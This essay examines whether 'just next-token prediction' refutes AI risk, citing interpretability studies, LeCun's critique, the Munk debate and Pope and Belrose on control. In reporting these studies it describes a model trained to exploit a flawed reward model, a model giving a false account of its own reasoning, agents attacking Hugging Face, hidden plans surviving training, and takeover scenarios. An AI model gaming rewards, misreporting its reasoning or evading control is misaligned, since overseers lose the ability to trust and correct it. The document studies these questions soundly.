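Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The original network is very hard to read because each neuron tends to do many unrelated jobs, so the researchers used a "replacement model", which their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes. In this model, part of the original is replaced with a more readable component trained to imitate it. The replacement model's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or words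 that rhyme with "it". Researchers can trace which features influence which, form a hypothesis, and test it by turning features up or down in the original model.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas active between the prompt and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests it was not relying only on an answer memorised from a similar sentence. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently using a memorised shortcut and a two-step inference at the same time.

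The poems are more relevant to planning. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written the first word of that line, whereas a model that considered only the next word would not have looked for a rhyme until it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they also activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" before the second line. The model ended the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time, and usually led up to it sensibly. In a poem about moonlight, for instance, it described "a lone white rabbit" on a path.

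This refutes the claim that predicting the next token rules out planning. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Choosing a rhyme one line ahead is also a very limited form of planning.

### How the model adds

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what happens when the model adds 36 and 59. It combines two calculations rather than using the method children learn at school. One set of features estimates the answer at about 92. Another uses only the last digits and a memorised table to find that 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

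Some of the same features were active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, and the model used its feature for adding a 6 and a 9 to arrive at 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year became 1998. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised sums.

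Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, but the model hadn't done it this way. They attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to add because adding reduced the penalty, and learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text.

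Both sides can use this example. The model computes sums, so the claim that it just repeats text is wrong. But when it explained its own reasoning, it did just repeat the sort of thing people write, and the explanation was false. Critics are right to warn against taking a chatbot's description of itself at face value.

A later Anthropic study examined how a model predicts where the line breaks fall in a page of text, a task that is purely next-token prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the study in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The model has to count the characters in the current line. A separate feature for every possible count would require a hundred features for a hundred-character line, while a single feature that grew with the count would be too imprecise. The model instead represents the count as a position on a helix in six-dimensional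 space, and rotates the helix to compare the count with the length of the line. Alexander admits that he only half understands the geometry, but the mechanism is clearly not a table of which word tends to follow which. Since it is only a way of counting characters, it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

These studies have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. Even there, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on the same model, because the company hasn't released it. The results are good evidence that a next-token predictor can do these things, but very weak evidence about how often it does.

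### After pre-training

The phrase is also out of date as a description of training. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is now often wrong to say that companies train language models only to predict the next token. Companies also use reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes what the model's probabilities mean. After pre-training, a probability of 0.4 for "stove" is an estimate of how often a writer would put that word next. If a model then solves a maths problem in one attempt out of five, reinforcement learning makes the tokens in that attempt more likely, even if no person has ever written a solution that way. The model still produces tokens one at a time, but the probabilities now reflect what has earned a high score rather than what a writer would put next.

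Anthropic's researchers studied an extreme case, a model they had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system. When a user asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then reminded the user to call 911 after witnessing a crime. It added the 911 reminder in 42 percent of 50 samples and urged the user to vote in another 56 percent. After the researchers suppressed the features connected with the scoring flaws, those figures fell to 6 percent and zero. A person would be very unlikely to write such advice after a list of law schools, so it makes sense only as a result of the later training. Because the researchers created the problem on purpose, the study doesn't show how often companies create such problems by accident, or whether ordinary models have stable aims.

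The journalist Kelsey Piper has also argued that models do more than predict, citing the training they receive after pre-training. Astral Codex Ten reports that her commenters were unsatisfied and replied that this training adds extra layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. They have a point about quantity, since Hussain and colleagues agree that most of the data and computing power still goes into pre-training. But a relatively small amount of later training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, turning a program that continues documents into one that answers questions.

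Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 is different, because although many people use it as a lubricant, its makers have hardly changed the formula they developed to displace water. The three philosophers conclude that language models are like Play-Doh, because companies have retrained them to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable argument about what to call the models, but it has less to do with what they can do, since Play-Doh would be just as soft if it were still sold as wallpaper cleaner.

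### Children, murderers and primes

Hussain and colleagues use the word "Justaism", which they credit to Scott Aaronson, for dismissing a model as "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine without specifying what capacity it lacks. A simple objective doesn't necessarily produce a simple system. They reply that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants.

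The analogy shows that a model's abilities can't be inferred from its training objective, but it doesn't establish what language models can do. Hussain and colleagues don't argue that models think, and they allow that the world in which people evolved may have been richer than online text.

Scott Alexander goes further and argues that people are predictors in much the same sense as language models. He relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns mainly by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting when it is wrong. Someone doing a sum isn't thinking about predictions, or about having children, so there is no reason to expect a model's internal workings to look like prediction either. If predictive coding turns out to be a poor theory of the brain, the close parallel between people and models would fail, but the comparison with evolution would still hold.

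Alexander also mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. The monk wants something quite different from what evolution selected for, and a system trained to predict text might likewise end up pursuing something other than prediction. This should worry anyone who finds the slogan comforting, because we can't infer from the training objective alone that the system will only ever pursue prediction.

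Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that getting better at predicting text requires getting better at understanding it. His example was a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal. Predicting that name well requires following the plot.

This is true of perfect prediction, but training might never achieve it. Suppose the novel has five suspects. A model that guesses among them gives the right name a probability of 0.2 and gets a penalty of 1.6, while one that solves the crime and gives the name 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1. Solving the crime therefore lowers the penalty by 1.5 on a single token, which averages out to 0.000015 per token over a 100,000-token novel. Slightly better grammar would lower the average far more. Sutskever's argument is stronger for abilities that help predict many tokens, such as keeping track of who is in the room.

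Some people grant that prediction can produce real abilities but think those abilities can't exceed the human level, because people wrote the text. Yudkowsky argued against this in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, on the grounds that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply 89 by 97 and write down "8,633 = 89 × 97", but to predict what follows the equals sign, a model must find the factors of 8,633. With large enough primes, nobody on Earth could factor the product.

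So next-token prediction has no ceiling at the human level. Yudkowsky accepted that a GPT model would fail at large primes, and we can't tell from his argument how far training will get in practice. Reinforcement learning makes a ceiling at the human level even less likely, because a program that passes its tests gets a high score whether or not a person could have written it.

### What the phrase gets right

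There are better arguments for the deflationary claim than the slogan "just next-token prediction". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two ways of debunking the idea that language models have minds. One is to argue that their apparently intelligent behaviour isn't robust, and the other is to explain that behaviour by where it came from. The paper concludes that neither is decisive, partly because both tend to assume their conclusion. But both strategies are more useful for deciding how far to trust a model, which is a separate question from whether it has a mind.

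Some evidence about robustness comes from Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Someone who knew how to shift letters would do about equally well on both. The model was evidently relying on what people tend to write, as we would expect from its training. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figures are old, but they show that the training objective can affect performance even on tasks that have nothing to do with writing likely sentences. Hussain and colleagues take such results as evidence that a model's abilities are limited, not that it has none, which seems right.

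The origin of a behaviour often explains a lot about it too. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it suggested pickleball. The model had no information about him, but the name of a sport was likely to come next. Later training teaches models to admit ignorance in such cases, and the researchers found features that do this by default, until features for a familiar name switch them off. This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal. That mistake is less surprising if you think of the model as a predictor of plausible text rather than as a librarian.

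Bender and colleagues are also right that readers supply much of the meaning themselves, which weakens some of the evidence for risk. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may be continuing the kind of story people have written about robots for a century, so the sentence is very poor evidence of fear. We would need to see what the system does when it can act, and whether it does the same when the prompt doesn't resemble a story.

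Their claim that models have no access to meaning is harder to assess. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that largely the same features handled the request in each language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. The model was therefore representing more than particular strings of words. Bender could answer that a link between words in three languages is still not a link between words and the world. That dispute depends largely on what counts as meaning, and it may never show whether the models are safe.

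### Whether harm requires understanding

Even if language models understand nothing, it doesn't follow that they are safe. A chess engine is "just arithmetic" and doesn't know what a king is or that it is playing a game, yet it beats the world champion. The translation software that got a man arrested also didn't understand either language.

The risk argument doesn't depend on whether models understand what they do. Capability requires a system that plans better than people, and a critic who says that models don't really understand their plans hasn't denied that the plans might work. A chess engine is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board, and a language model that only produced text for people to read would also be limited, though less so. An agent can do far more because a program acts on the model's text. If the model correctly predicts what a skilled intruder would type,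 and the program types it, they will break into the system just as the intruder would.

The claim that models can't plan would be much more reassuring if it were true. The training objective doesn't establish it and the poems count against it, so a critic would need evidence of what models fail at. There could be plenty of such evidence, since planning a takeover is much harder than planning a rhyme. A critic could argue, with support from tests, that today's agents lose track of long tasks or do badly in situations unlike their training. That would be a good argument against Capability for as long as the test results supported it.

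Describing a model as a next-token predictor can't replace those tests, because the description fits too many different systems. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that can't explain why only one of them can explain how to whisk an egg. Nor can it explain why some models are more dangerous than others. The description was true of GPT-2, which struggled to stay on one subject for a page, and in the same loose sense it is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

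### Two ways of knowing how a model works

When critics say that people worried about AI don't understand how language models work, they may mean that these people don't know how engineers make the models. This knowledge is useful, because someone who thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, or remembers every conversation it has ever had, will worry about the wrong things. But the basic method takes an afternoon to learn, and Hinton and Bengio, who are among the worried, helped to invent it.

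The charge can also mean that they don't know what a trained model computes. In that sense it is true of everyone, including the person making it. Lindsey and colleagues, who work for a company that builds language models, write that the mechanisms behind the models' abilities are mostly unknown. They compare their field to biology, where the simple process of evolution produced complicated organisms. A greyhound breeder may likewise know how to produce a faster dog without knowing what happens inside its muscles.

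"It's just next-token prediction" sounds authoritative because the speaker knows how engineers train the model and talks as if that settled what the model had learned. An honest speaker would say, "Nobody knows in any detail what these models compute, but I doubt it is anything dangerous." Many well-informed people share that doubt, but they need further reasons for it, and our ignorance of what the models compute doesn't prove danger either.

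The ignorance does matter for Control, though. An engineer who could read a network as easily as code might see before deployment that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Lindsey and colleagues think their methods may sometimes catch such problems. But they say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only a modest reason to think it safe, because there would be a significant chance that the methods had missed something.

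## The claim that language models are a dead end

Many critics say only that a language model "just" predicts the next token, but LeCun has explained in some detail what he thinks such a model can't do and why he thinks more training won't help. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covers a talk in which he explained why he considers language models a dead end and why he left Meta to build "world models" at AMI Labs. If he is right, Capability fails for the machines most people now have in mind when they worry about AI.

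### The missing abilities

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said that intelligent beings understand the physical world, remember things for a long time, reason and plan. He said that language models do none of this, or do it only in "a very primitive way".

Engineers can partly work around the lack of memory. A finished model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, so a model that helps someone on Monday retains nothing of it on Tuesday. But an agent can save notes to a file and load them later. Although clumsy, this lets the agent continue a long job.

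Planning is harder. LeCun thinks it requires a world model, which predicts what would happen next from the present state of the world and a possible action. A system with a good world model could compare many actions before taking any of them. His usual example, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces, is a trip from his New York office to Paris. He would divide it into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then divide getting to the airport into going down to the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to standing up from his chair. Nobody could plan the whole trip as muscle movements, partly because nobody knows in advance how bad the traffic will be. LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a machine to find these levels of detail for itself.

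He also argues that solving a new problem takes search, in which one part of a system proposes answers and another checks them. "There's no search in a pure LLM" (large language model), he says in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. In his view, the model simply writes out an answer, like a distracted person replying to an easy question. Anthropic's experiments with rhymes count against the idea that a model never looks past the next word, but finding a rhyme is much simpler than comparing routes to Paris.

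### Text and sight

LeCun argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world partly because they get too little data. In 2024 he estimated that a language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 terabytes of text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which adds up to about 1,000 terabytes, 50 times as much as the text.

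The figure for the optic nerve was probably too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate nearer 2 megabytes a second, which would reduce the ratio from 50 to 5. LeCun now uses 2 megabytes a second. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report from November 2026, he also uses a larger figure for text, so text and sight both come to about 100 terabytes. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, although the 50-to-1 advantage that supported this conclusion has disappeared.

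It is not clear that bytes are the right measure. Fridman objected that language is already compressed. A video of two falling balls may take up millions of bytes, but a student learns more physics from a sentence of fewer than a hundred bytes saying that heavy and light objects fall at the same speed.

LeCun's own research supports this objection. He spent about ten years trying to train networks to predict the next frames of a video. A language model can give a probability to every possible token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun's solution, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), converts the video into a more abstract description and makes predictions about that, ignoring details that nobody could predict. If an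 intelligent system should ignore most of what it sees, the raw amount of visual data is a poor measure of how much a child learns from it.

People blind from birth grow up intelligent, so visual data can't be essential. LeCun could reply that they learn by touch, which he thinks carries about as much data as sight.

His better evidence is what machines fail to do. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in a speech in Seoul in October 2026, he returned to his example of the teenager learning to drive and pointed out that nobody has yet built a car that drives itself everywhere. In 2024 he made a similar point about loading a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in one go. These examples suggest that today's methods miss something about the physical world, but they don't show that a system needs to understand that world before it can do harm through a computer.

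### Errors that compound

LeCun also has a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long answers, which a model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If errors are independent and are never corrected, the chance that all n tokens are fine is (1 − e)ⁿ.

The probability that an answer is correct falls quickly as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct less than 0.01 percent of the time. To get 1,000 tokens right half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.07 percent.

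The multiplication is right, but its assumptions often fail. LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". Most tokens in an answer are easy, and a few matter a great deal. If only 10 of the 1,000 tokens have a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the rest have none, the answer is correct about 90 percent of the time.

The assumption that mistakes are never corrected matters even more. A typist who hits the wrong key once in every hundred strokes would almost never produce a clean page without a delete key, but does fine with one. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write "that's wrong, let me try again" and continue from there.

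Suppose that with each new token, an answer that is on track has a chance e of going wrong, and an answer that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track. Over time, the share of answers on track, p, settles where as many go wrong as recover. At that point p × e = (1 − p) × r, so p = r / (r + e). With an error rate of 1 percent and a repair rate of 10 percent, p settles at about 91 percent, however long the answers get.

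| Chance of going wrong, per token | Chance of repair, per token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |

LeCun's result is the special case in which r is zero. r may be close to zero when a model invents a fact and cannot look it up, or when an agent has already sent an email. The assumption fits programming poorly, because an agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. An outside test also lets a system make several attempts. If each attempt has a 37 percent chance of success and the test reliably recognises success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99 percent of the time.

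Errors do compound, but how badly depends on whether the model can detect them. We have to measure that ability, because we can't infer it from the fact that the model generates one token at a time.

### The prediction and the record

In June 2023 LeCun made a prediction that we can now begin to check. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports him saying at a Meta event in Paris that within a few years people would almost completely abandon language models for better methods. Later that month, in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, he bet that "autoregressive LLMs", which write token by token, would disappear within five years. He expected people to replace them with systems that were easier to control and could reason and perhaps plan.

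The bet runs until June 2028, so he hasn't lost it. But well over half the time has passed, and companies have moved in the opposite direction.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three months before LeCun's prediction, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A correction in March had already cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

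If the error formula holds and models don't repair their mistakes, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is inversely proportional to its error rate. Going from 3.5 minutes to 214 therefore requires an error rate about 60 times lower, or enough repair to have the same effect. Compounding errors have not set a fixed limit on what these models can do.

But the same formula partly supports LeCun on reliability. Under a constant error rate, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take about 14 minutes or less. METR didn't measure this, and real errors aren't so regular, but a company that needs work to be right nearly every time may find a 16-hour horizon much less useful than it sounds.

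Benchmark scores have also risen. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different versions of the test, because between the two results Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

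ARC-AGI-3 tests planning more directly. It puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score it had verified for a leading model was about 0.5 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model reads. The gap between those two scores shows how much can depend on the software around a model. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

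People use language models too heavily to be about to abandon them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, although the share that saw any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but nobody outside the company has checked that. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The gap evidently arose because writing code is only part of producing software.

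LeCun might answer that the best systems are no longer pure language models. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that some now produce many candidate answers and use another network to choose among them, which he calls a primitive form of search. This answer deserves some credit, since he said in 2023 that the successors to language models would reason. But these systems still write their answers one token at a time, and companies built them by extending language models. If every improvement means that a system no longer counts as a "pure" language model, the claim that pure ones are a dead end can be true and still not rule out anything companies are likely to build.

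### The exception for mathematics and software

LeCun's account of what the models can do has changed somewhat. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He explained that these two fields involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the physical world is much harder to predict. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also reports him saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction, and that current systems aren't smart enough to control humanity.

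His conversation with Manyika includes an explanation that seems better: a computer can run a program or check a proof. Such checks provide a reliable score for training and feedback to the model when it makes a mistake. This would also explain why progress has been so uneven, since nobody has a quick automatic check for a good business strategy or a kind letter.

This is a large exception when the subject is risk. Breaking into computers mostly involves software, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and so does much of the work of improving AI. An AI system could do both without understanding physical objects such as dishwashers. LeCun can reasonably answer that taking over the world would also require dealing with people and physical things, which would be much harder for a system that was good only at mathematics and code.

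Other researchers share LeCun's doubts about language models. The Chinese report that gives his latest figures for text and sight compares his view with that of Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues in a paper that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy thinks AI systems need to run simulations in virtual worlds to develop some physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. Both men treat these limits as a problem for researchers to solve, and LeCun has started a company to solve it.

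### What a dead end would mean for risk

LeCun told Manyika, as he had told Ng, that he had no doubt machines would eventually match people in every domain, so he denies Capability only for language models. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks language models have a 30 percent chance of leading to machines that plan better than people by 2050, and that all other methods combined have an independent 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. If LeCun convinces this person that language models have no chance, the total falls to 30 percent. That is a real reduction and might give researchers more time to work on safety, but it is too small to make the danger negligible.

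He also thinks that language models would be dangerous if he turned out to be wrong about their limits. He told The Hub that they are "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, which he doesn't expect. Kahn quotes him saying of people who call the models unsafe, "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future." His reassurance depended on people giving the models up. (In Seoul he was more relaxed about them, and said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.)

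This makes his prediction important for Control as well. In an interview with The Hub, LeCun repeated his claim that people will hold AI back if they can't make it safe. His examples were the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers considered in the 1950s and gave up because they were too dangerous. Those are good examples of people stopping in time, but nobody was earning money from nuclear cars. Companies earn billions from language models and have kept expanding them despite the faults LeCun described. He could answer that today's models aren't dangerous enough for anyone to stop expanding them.

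LeCun's own design raises a different worry, because he wants to build systems that search for actions that achieve a given objective, subject to safety constraints. This would make them much more like Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is, so a great deal would depend on getting the objective and the constraints right. He told The Hub that nobody had built his potential solution for making AI safe, "so we don't know if it works", but moments later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

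Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks LeCun's plan would fail. In *Munk AI debate*, a 2023 online post, he writes that it would produce human-level systems that pursue their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, yet he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 percent. He may be wrong about the danger, but these two views are consistent.

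### The Munk Debate

Byrnes was writing about a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, in which these questions became badly mixed up. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out, which he also set out for The Hub. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible might use an obedient one. Or people might voluntarily hand over control, because companies and armies run by AI would outcompete the rest, until nobody needed humans for anything. The last case doesn't require any machine to resist its makers, so it could happen even if LeCun is right that machines needn't want to dominate.

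Bengio argued that the brain is a machine, so there is no scientific reason people couldn't build an equally intelligent one. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, he accepted that current systems were poor at reasoning and said nobody knew how long it would take to fix this. He also counted a permanent loss of control as an existential threat, even if people survived it.

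LeCun repeated his comparison with jet engines. He said engineers would start with systems about as smart as a mouse, check that they behaved well, and only then make them smarter. He thought that good people would far outnumber malicious users and have better AI.

Mitchell argued that there was no scientific evidence for an existential threat in the foreseeable future, and that talking about one distracted people from present harms such as disinformation. She thought it was a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every way but without the common sense to understand their requests. She thought society was so complex that it would be very hard for anyone to destroy humanity with AI.

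Byrnes complained that all four speakers and the moderator kept arguing about language models and when advanced AI would arrive, although the motion mentioned neither. He argued that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still be a threat, an example similar to Russell's asteroid. He criticized his own side too, and thought Bengio came close to conceding that the danger mattered only if such AI was less than 20 years away.

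The complaint is mostly right. In Byrnes's summary, LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years by a different route, so showing that language models couldn't reach that level did almost nothing to defeat the motion. The subject still had some relevance, because Bengio and Tegmark treated the progress of language models as a reason to expect superhuman AI within 5 to 20 years, and LeCun was entitled to dispute their evidence. But to show that there was no threat, he needed his argument about careful engineering, which concerns Control.

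Mitchell's case was different, because she doubted every route. According to Byrnes, she thought that language models have fundamental limits, that LeCun's research programme would also fail, and that dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future. If she is right on all three points, Capability fails for that period. She and LeCun were on the same side of the debate but disagreed about its most important question.

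But her claim needs much more support than his, because she has to rule out methods that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes points out that thirty years earlier, deep learning was an obscure part of AI. Other researchers are working on the abilities that critics say are missing, such as causal reasoning and an intuitive grasp of physics. He thinks nobody should be 99 percent sure that all of them will fail for another thirty years. The rapid progress since 2023 makes that confidence even harder to justify, though it doesn't refute Mitchell, since the models may still hit a limit.

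Her point about common sense doesn't fill the gap because, like Ng's claim that today's systems know what people want, it doesn't show that a system would act on what it understands. Byrnes gives the example of sociopaths, some of whom understand moral rules but don't care about them.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's page, records a three-point swing to the opponents and declares them the winners, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the swing at four points. The electronic voting reportedly failed at the end and people voted later by email, so the two groups of voters may have differed. A Munk Debates announcement (2023) says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their minds, but more may have done so, because switches in opposite directions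 cancel out in the swing.

A clear majority still supported the motion by any of these counts. A swing this small could also have happened without the opponents arguing better. If 10 percent of the people on each side had switched at random, support would have fallen from 67 percent to about 64, because the larger side had more people to lose.

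## The claim that the risk argument describes a different machine

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, expects methods like those behind today's language models to keep improving, so he does not argue that they are a dead end. He disputes the usual inferences about what the resulting machines will aim for. He and his co-author Nora Belrose think these inferences fit an imagined program that pursues one fixed goal. Engineers instead train networks on examples, mostly text written by people, and a trained network picks up a huge number of habits from those examples.

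This is the best version of "you don't understand how language models work", because Pope and Belrose say what the worried side has misunderstood and which premises fail as a result. If a network's aims usually resemble the behaviour in its training data, Aims is improbable. If developers can adjust a network far more precisely than anyone can adjust a person, they should be able to correct its faults, which counts against Control. Conflict is also much weaker, because Russell's coffee robot pressed the button only because one goal outweighed everything else.

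Pope is familiar with the argument he rejects. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he calls himself an "alignment insider" and puts the chance of doom at around 5 percent. That September he won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, his winning essay attacked the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its values diverge from ours.

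### Evolution and ice cream

Pope was answering a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued from human evolution, as he often does. Yudkowsky expects a trained AI, like Scott Alexander's celibate monk, to want something other than what it was selected for. His example was ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors could find, and suits our taste buds better than the foods we evolved to want, such as honey and cooked gazelle.

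Pope replies that evolution and training act on different things. Evolution selected genes, which set up the brain and determine what it finds rewarding, and each child then learns its skills and values from scratch. In AI, the code that runs the training corresponds to the genes, and the numbers inside the network correspond to the connections in a child's brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly. Pope compares evolution's influence on our values to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before take-off.

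On Pope's account, our ancestors learned to like gazelle because they ate it and found it rewarding, and people today learn to like ice cream in the same way. These are two runs of the same learning process on different data, so they don't show how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from another network whose exact workings nobody knows.

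The correction is sound, and it weakens the most popular analogy for training that goes wrong. But Pope's advice runs into Russell's problem again, because developers can withhold the reward only from bad actions they recognise. An AI that kept learning from a fixed source of reward after its release would also be in much the same position as a person discovering ice cream.

Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's research institute, used evolution again in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), his reply to a later essay by Pope and Belrose. He imagines people who have trained squirrels to reproduce well and see no sign of them inventing birth control. He says this isn't substantial evidence about what the squirrels would do if they became smarter. Pope answered that reasoning from evolution to machine learning was only slightly less absurd than reasoning from dairy products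 to cheesy jokes. That is too dismissive, because Soares's point doesn't need evolution. Good behavior from a system that isn't yet able to misbehave doesn't show how it would act once it could.

### White boxes

Soares was answering "AI is easy to control", an essay Pope and Belrose published in late 2023 on their website, AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their main comparison, between training an AI and bringing up a child. In their account, parents can only set an example, reward and punish, and most people still turn out reasonably kind. Developers can calculate how to change every number in a network to get the behaviour they want. They can also reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

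Pope and Belrose called networks "white boxes" for this reason. Soares objected that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood. The term referred to adjusting a network, which someone can do without knowing how it works inside. Soares had said he only skimmed the essay, and on this point he answered an argument Pope and Belrose weren't making.

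Byrnes asked everyone to stop using the terms and agree on two facts. The first is that if a model writes "apple" when it could have written "banana", he might need decades to find a satisfying explanation, whereas the designers of an airplane that pitches to the left could probably explain the fault quickly. The second is that anyone with a copy of the model can read and adjust all of its numbers, which nobody can do even with the brain of a mouse. He thought neither fact was enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

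Pope and Belrose also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because it could turn the circuits that held the plan into something more useful. This is plausible when a network has little room to spare. But training changes a number in the network only when the change improves the score. A plan that never affects what the model writes doesn't change the score, so only competition for space would push training to remove it. Byrnes added that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every such desire.

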